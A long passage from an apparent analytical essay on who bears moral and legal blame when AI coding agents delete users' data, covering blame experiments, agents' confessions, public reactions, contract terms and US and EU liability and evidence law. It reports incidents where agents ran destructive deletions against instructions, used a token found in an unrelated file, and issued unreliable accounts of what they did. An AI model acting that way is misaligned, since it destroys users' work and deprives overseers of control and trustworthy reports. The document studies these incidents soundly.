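The third premise depends on blame being a fixed amount to divide, which isn't always true. If two drivers race and one of them hits a pedestrian, most people would blame both drivers severely.

Joo tested the premise by making an AI seem more human. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had misallocated vaccines or censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were told that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants in this experiment divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

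| | Plain description | Human-like description |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings (1–7): AI | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Separate ratings (1–7): company | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Shares of 100%: AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Shares of 100%: company | 29.5% | 23.2% |

The human-like description increased blame of the AI both when people divided 100% of the blame among the parties and when they rated each party separately. They blamed the company less only when dividing the blame. On the separate ratings they blamed it slightly more, though chance could explain that rise. The drop in the company's share may be partly due to the requirement that shares total 100%, since a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. But that reduction could have fallen on other parties, and the company lost 6.3 points, more than the 4.4 the AI gained.

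That drop is weak evidence. The two groups' averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation ($d = -0.34$). The result was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$) only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size with the more usual two-tailed test, each group would need about

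$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 136$$

people. Joo's groups had about 50 each.

Carro and Lagnado found signs that people divide blame among the parties involved, even when their ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. When the AI was described as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Adding the AI's developer also reduced blame for the user but hardly changed blame for the AI. These comparisons used participants from separate experiments, so differences between the samples could explain some of the change. If the effect is real, adding another party to blame may reduce the user's blame more than anyone else's. The experiments did not test whether mentioning an AI reduces blame for its developer.

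Nguyen and colleagues investigated what happens when people can no longer blame the AI. They told their mock jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, then asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants in a case about a leaked manuscript had started with the same division but responded differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
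| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B divided it in proportion to the existing shares. Participant C gave the victim and the user more than the AI's share and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. If $a$ is the AI's original share and $\Delta_D$ is the change in the company's share, the leakage is

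$$L = a - \Delta_D.$$

For participant C, that is 15 − (−10) = 25 points. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI (73%). If dividing the AI's share in proportion doesn't count as leakage, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

So a company often escapes part of the AI's share of the blame, but it can't count on escaping all of it. The study can't show that people would have blamed the company more if nobody had mentioned the AI as a possible culprit, because every participant started with the AI on the list.

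Joo's results suggest that a confession such as "I panicked" might increase blame of an agent by attributing an emotion to it, much as the guitar suggested that Tony had a personality. However, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in the AI systems that people use every day. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo found correlations above 0.36, but asked about the AI in the story. Joo's question is probably more relevant here, because a confession is also about a particular agent.

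### What a machine's apology changes

Most experiments on machine apologies measure trust. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave a patient faulty advice about fish oil. The AI then either attributed the error to inaccurate information it had retrieved or said the patient had not told it enough. People's trust recovered more when the AI blamed itself. The experiment doesn't show whether this worked better than simply correcting the advice, because it only compared the AI blaming itself with the AI blaming the patient.

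*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot regained more trust when it corrected its own error than when the correction came from elsewhere, though some participants still trusted it less than before. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people chose between apologies for three kinds of mistake. They generally preferred one that explained the error. But they favoured an empathic one when the chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers to a woman, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation.

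These studies don't measure whether an apology changes how much people blame the developer or the user. Someone can trust a company more after an apology and still think it should pay for the damage, so an agent's apology might help its developer keep customers who blame it just as much as before. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which victims put more blame on those who accepted fault, but not on those who pointed to outside causes.

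Researchers could test the displacement argument fairly cheaply. They could describe one deletion to everyone, with a careless user, a credential that allowed too much and a hosting company that deleted data immediately. Only the agent's message would vary:

- One group would see no message.
- Another would see a plain list of events.
- The third would see a dramatic confession.
- The fourth would see a report that also mentioned the credential and the immediate deletion.

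Participants would rate each party's blame separately, then divide 100% of the blame among the parties. If people blamed the companies less after the confession than after the plain list, the agent's self-blame would be the likely reason. If the two messages had the same effect, the dramatic language would matter less than critics fear. Four groups of 136 would require 544 participants, less than three times as many as Nguyen and colleagues recruited.

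### Who took the blame in public

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes to the platform, rather than using the Replit agent's confession to protect his company. In his published posts, he treated the deletion as Replit's problem to fix and didn't blame Lemkin, though he didn't say outright that Replit was at fault.

Other companies blame the user. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) studied a strategy in which a company denies responsibility for a chatbot's failure and points to causes such as customers' misuse. Amazon reportedly described an outage linked to its coding agent, Kiro, as user error. If the user was an Amazon engineer, that description would shift blame from the product to an employee but keep it inside the company.

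Crane used the PocketOS confession against the companies. The more damning the agent's account of itself was, the worse it made Cursor's safeguards look. The displacement argument predicts the opposite, that a confession will shift blame away from people and companies.

Most commenters near the top of the Hacker News thread on Crane's post blamed him. "Funny how he points the finger at everyone but himself", one wrote. Some gave Railway part of the blame for issuing such a powerful token without a clear warning. One sympathised with Crane because he had believed Cursor's promises about its safeguards. Several objected to the word "confession", and one thought quoting the agent's statement as a "gotcha" showed Crane did not understand how the technology works.

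These critics also used the confession against Crane. It quoted the rule against guessing, and one commenter observed that the company behind that rule had itself made "a heck of a lot of assumptions", including about what its token could do and where its backups were. Agents that confess to breaking their instructions often quote them, so readers can judge the user's instructions as well as the agent's conduct.

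Reddit users were similarly hard on the developer who lost 48,000 files. TechRadar reports that his post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, and quotes a Reddit bot's summary that called the loss "a major skill issue". A bot's summary is poor evidence of how many people held that view, but it suggests that readers could enjoy the agent's "hilariously honest" message and still blame the developer for not keeping a remote copy.

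In both discussions, commenters accepted that the agent had deleted the data but did not think this settled who was to blame. That counts against the second premise, at least for people who know a lot about software. Readers who have never managed a backup might find the agent's account more persuasive. The commenters also had nothing to gain by blaming an agent for someone else's loss, which fits Dong and Bocian's finding.

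Headlines often make the agent the subject. PC Gamer opened one with the Replit agent's line about destroying months of work, and NDTV wrote of Claude that "It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead". TechRadar's headline said that an agent had deleted 48,000 files and "then apologized for doing so". The Stack made the person the subject in its Replit story, which began, "A vibe-coding CEO managed to delete the production database". It then asked whether Lemkin had been gullible enough to believe the model without reading the manual.

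These few examples can't show how common either kind of headline is. Readers also don't always blame the subject of a sentence. When a headline says a bridge collapsed, they still want to know who built and inspected it. Directly below its headline, TechRadar called the case "classic" FAFO, slang for bringing trouble on oneself.

Victims can also publish their own accounts, as the developer Alexey Grigorev did in 2026 after a database was destroyed. There, users can explain what they decided and why, which an agent's confession rarely covers.

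### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a person close to it may take the blame even though they had little control over what it did. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the company that built it.

The user fits Elish's description better than the agent does. Crane and the stock-options developer lost data, did much of the work of recovering from the loss, and then faced public criticism. An agent that confesses offers to take the blame, but it loses nothing by doing so, and commenters on the PocketOS and stock-options incidents mostly ignored the offer.

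Some of that criticism was fair. The stock-options developer could have kept a remote copy, so blaming him for not having one doesn't make him a crumple zone. But also blaming him for the flaw in the agent's cleanup script means blaming him for something he hardly controlled. Similarly, Crane's company was responsible for the token on its computer but not for Railway's missing delay.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how often people blame the nearest human. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) found that people blamed the drivers of ordinary cars more than the users of autonomous ones. As the humans became less involved, people shifted blame to other parties. This suggests a user who gives an agent a task and walks away would be blamed less than one who approves every command.

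Other results suggest that people judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same conduct. Awad and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their bank-hacking story: an AI asked a human to make money, and the human chose to hack the accounts. People gave the human an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same choice.

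Many deletions by coding agents involve mistakes by both the user and the agent, as the PocketOS case did. If Awad's result applies to them, people will tend to excuse the agent and blame the user. Blame leakage could add to the user's share. Nguyen and colleagues counted the victim and the user separately, but the person who loses a database has often set up the agent that deleted it. In the example above, such a person's share of the fault would rise from 45% to 70% under participant C's second division.

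### When less blame means less accountability

Even if confessions reduced the blame people place on companies, the companies wouldn't necessarily be less accountable in Bovens's sense. People can be angry with an agent and still demand payment from the firm that sold it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

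A confession can even increase the pressure on a company. Crane's post probably attracted more attention because it included one, and Railway responded publicly within days. It is unclear how much the confession contributed, since a customer's public complaint about lost data might have been enough to get the same attention and response.

The Replit case suggests a more serious danger, that an agent's unreliable account may take the place of the company's own. Few people seem to have pressed Replit for its missing postmortem, perhaps because the confession satisfied their curiosity or because they lost interest once Lemkin had his data back. Reporters and customers can reduce this danger by asking the company which permission allowed the command to run, who granted it and whether the log is available.

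## Who is legally responsible for the damage

Nobody can sue an AI agent. Statutes let companies own property, sign contracts and appear in court, but coding agents have no such legal status. Someone who loses data must therefore claim against a person or a company. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for damage, doesn't depend on whether the agent could deserve blame.

Several companies could face claims over the PocketOS deletion. A traveller who found no car waiting could claim against the rental firm, which could claim against PocketOS, the supplier of its booking software. PocketOS could then claim against Cursor, whose harness ran the command, Anthropic, whose model wrote it, or Railway, whose API carried it out. Each claim needs its own legal ground, usually breach of contract or negligence (a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm).

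### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada has already tried to treat its AI as a separate party, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on a page it linked to, customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

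The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

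Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, so it carries limited weight elsewhere. The facts also differ from those of most deletions, because Moffatt had no control over the chatbot, whereas people who use coding agents choose some of the permissions and often supply the credentials. Rivers also held that Air Canada had not proved its defence based on its contract terms, because it had not given the tribunal a copy of them. The maker of a coding agent would probably provide its terms.

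The closest parallel to Moffatt's case is an agent's false statement about recovery. If an agent wrongly said that deleted files were gone for good, and a user who believed it overwrote them by continuing to work, the user could claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt successfully did. The user would have to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Reasonable reliance would probably be the hardest to prove. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, for example, users agree not to "rely on any Suggestion as a source of truth", and the definition of a suggestion is broad enough to include an agent's answers.

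### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

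The word "used" extends the section beyond AI companies to businesses that use AI. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had acted entirely on its own. Cursor and Anthropic couldn't use that defence against PocketOS either, if California law governed the claim.

The section creates no new liability. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground, and the defendant keeps several answers:

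- **Other affirmative defences.** These are reasons why a defendant should not have to pay even if the claimant's facts are right, such as a limit on liability in a contract.
- **Causation.** Cursor might argue that PocketOS lost its weekend because Railway's backups looked unavailable, not because of the deletion.
- **Foreseeability.** A defendant can argue that nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of harm.
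- **Comparative fault.** A defendant can offer evidence that another person or entity was partly to blame, which may reduce its own share of the damages.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because defendants can bring back much of what the section excludes by arguing that the damage was unforeseeable. A defendant cannot argue that the agent decided on its own, but might still argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would search an unrelated file for a token. Courts will have to separate these arguments, even though the evidence for both is almost the same. The foreseeability argument should be weak in most deletion cases, and each publicised deletion weakens it further.

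Comparative fault could matter more. A jury can assign part of the fault to a user who had no backup, though not to the AI. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors not to assign fault to the AI, many moved part of its share to the victim or the user. AB 316 doesn't prevent a real jury from doing the same.

### What the terms of service leave to the user

The strongest defence in practice is probably the contract. Cursor has one set of terms for individuals and another, its *Master Services Agreement*, for businesses. Replit's commercial agreement limits its liability to businesses (Replit, 2026). ConductAtlas' archive of companies' policies quotes the relevant clause of Replit's consumer terms in *Limitation on all categories of damages*. It also has a *Provision record* for Anthropic's consumer terms and a separate *Provision record* for its business terms.

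| Terms | Limit on what the company owes | Lost data |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | At the user's risk if commands run automatically |
| Cursor, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability, whether the loss is direct or indirect |
| Replit, consumers | No liability even for direct damages, as far as the law allows | No separate rule in the quoted clause |
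| Replit, businesses | 12 months' fees, for direct damages only | No separate rule |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No separate rule in the quoted clause |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, with some exceptions | No liability for it as an indirect loss |

These limits are small compared with the losses. If Replit's current business terms had applied to Lemkin and he had paid nothing before the project, he could have claimed at most the roughly $633 he had spent by the time of the deletion, however much the contacts were worth. The refund Masad offered may therefore have been close to that maximum.

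Proving gross negligence might not help a business customer of Cursor much. It lifts the cap on liability, but the separate clause on lost data has no exception for gross negligence. A court might refuse to let a grossly negligent company rely on that clause, since both clauses apply only as far as the law permits.

Under both sets of Cursor's terms, a customer who turns on the feature that runs code without confirmation also accepts all the risks, expressly including data loss. A claim by PocketOS could depend on whether someone had turned that feature on, and neither the agent's confession nor Crane's account shows whether anyone had. It would also depend on the terms in force in April 2026, which may have differed from the current ones. But Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates a broader clause to June 2025. Under that clause, users bear all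 the risks of using the AI's suggestions.

Other companies also assume that customers will review an agent's output. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers the coding agent Devin, disclaims liability for a customer's "failure to review Output", and "Output" includes actions. The disclaimer is reasonable for code that sits in a file until someone reads it, but a user can review a deletion command only if the harness pauses before running it. Anthropic also makes consumers responsible for the actions Claude takes on their behalf.

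In its business agreement, Cursor warrants that its product will perform substantially as its documentation describes, and Replit makes much the same commitment in its own. If Cursor's documentation described a safeguard that then failed, PocketOS could claim breach of that warranty, although the limits on damages would still apply. A page of Replit's documentation could also help its customers. In it, Replit takes responsibility for the agent's harness and for backing up the databases Replit manages, while users are responsible for reviewing code and approving sensitive actions. Under that division, a missing backup would be Replit's failure. Responsibility for a deletion is less clear, because the page's examples of sensitive actions are deployments, changes to secrets and outbound calls, and don't include deletions.

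AB 316 may not apply to every Californian's claim. Under Cursor's terms, all disputes, including negligence claims, are governed by Texas law and must be heard in Texas courts. Courts sometimes refuse to apply a contract's choice of law when it would defeat an important policy of a state with a stronger interest in the case, but a customer would have to persuade the court to do so. Replit's business agreement is governed by California law. Its consumer terms require individual arbitration unless the user opts out in writing within 30 days, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

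A customer could try to avoid Cursor's liability cap by suing the model's developer. The cap in the business agreement covers only Cursor, the customer and their affiliates, although the agreement's warranty disclaimers also cover Cursor's model and cloud providers. If PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic, it would probably have to sue for negligence, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Treating deleted data as damaged property would avoid that problem, but the law on this is unsettled.

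### Family photographs and a booking database

Some European consumers will soon have a claim to compensation that no contract can remove. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Deletions before then remain under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. A directive generally can't bind a private company until a country has passed its own law, so consumers in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait.

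The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and online services. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant would still have to link the deletion to a defect, because an agent that carried out an unwise instruction might have worked as it should.

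Suppose the same faulty cleanup script runs on two computers in Spain in 2027, after Spain has adopted the new rules. It deletes 20 years of family photographs from one and a rental firm's bookings from the other.

| | Family photographs | Booking database |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | An individual, who can use the directive | A company, which can't |
| Use of the data | Private, so the loss counts | Professional, so it doesn't |
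| Likely financial loss | Perhaps only the cost of recovery | Lost bookings, refunds and staff time |
| Limits in the contract | They can't defeat the claim | They may apply, subject to national law |

The family has a stronger right to compensation than the rental firm, but may receive very little. The directive covers material loss, including the cost of restoring data, and leaves compensation for distress to national law. Twenty years of photographs may be irreplaceable but have almost no market value. If the family can restore them from a free backup, there may be no loss to compensate. The rental firm can calculate its financial losses, but must rely on its contract or ordinary negligence law to recover them.

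The directive excludes physical property only if people use it exclusively for work, but its preamble excludes any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses it privately. A photographer who puts a family picture in her advertising portfolio might therefore lose protection for that file, although the laptop it was on could still be covered.

The directive's rules on evidence may help consumers more than the damages do. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A screenshot in which the agent names the command it ran could help make a claim plausible. The family could then ask for the log,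 preferably before the developer deletes it.

Rivers reasoned similarly in Moffatt's case. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been, but it supplied no evidence, so he assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline. A company that kept a deletion log and refused to produce it could face the same inference.

### The confession in a US court

Machine output is generally not hearsay in US federal courts, which weakens one objection a company might raise if a claimant offers an agent's confession as proof in a deletion case. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone uses to prove that what it asserts is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence define the maker of a statement, called the declarant, as a person, which excludes machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map marker that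 Google Earth had placed and labelled automatically.

A confession is a harder case than a map marker because the marker's coordinates come from a calculation that someone can repeat, while an agent's text may echo the accusation that prompted it. If the agent repeats a user's instruction or another person's claim, a court might treat that part as the person's own statement and apply the hearsay rule to it.

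The claimant must also authenticate the text by offering enough evidence that it is what they say it is. Lemkin could testify that he took the screenshots and use Replit's log to confirm the wording. If fairness required it, Replit could ask the court to admit the rest of the conversation, including the prompts that Lemkin didn't publish.

That would prove only that the agent wrote the words. Under the rules, a claimant can authenticate the result of an automated process by describing the process "and showing that it produces an accurate result". Without published error rates, a claimant would struggle to show that for a confession. The problem is smaller when the claimant doesn't need the words to be true. Moffatt used a screenshot to show what the chatbot had told customers, and his claim succeeded because the information was wrong. If an agent misled a user about recovery, the user could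 use its message in the same way.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would add a further test for machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output would count as expert testimony from a human witness. The output would have to meet the standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027. An agent's statement that it ran a command probably wouldn't count as expert testimony, but its explanation of why the deletion spread to another environment might. An explanation such as "I panicked" would be unlikely to meet the standard.

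Even without Rule 707, a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A confession such as "A catastrophic failure on my part" could sway a jury without adding any facts to those in the log. These rules may never come up in smaller cases, because the tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and arbitrators usually have similar freedom.

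Executives' statements after a deletion may help a claimant more than anything the agent writes. In a case against Replit, Masad's post that the deletion "should never be possible" would probably be admissible as the company's own statement. A jury could reasonably give it more weight than the agent's confession, because Masad could consult Replit's records and a lawyer could question him about them. Replit's later decision to separate its databases would be less useful, because US courts don't let a party use later repairs to prove negligence or a defect.
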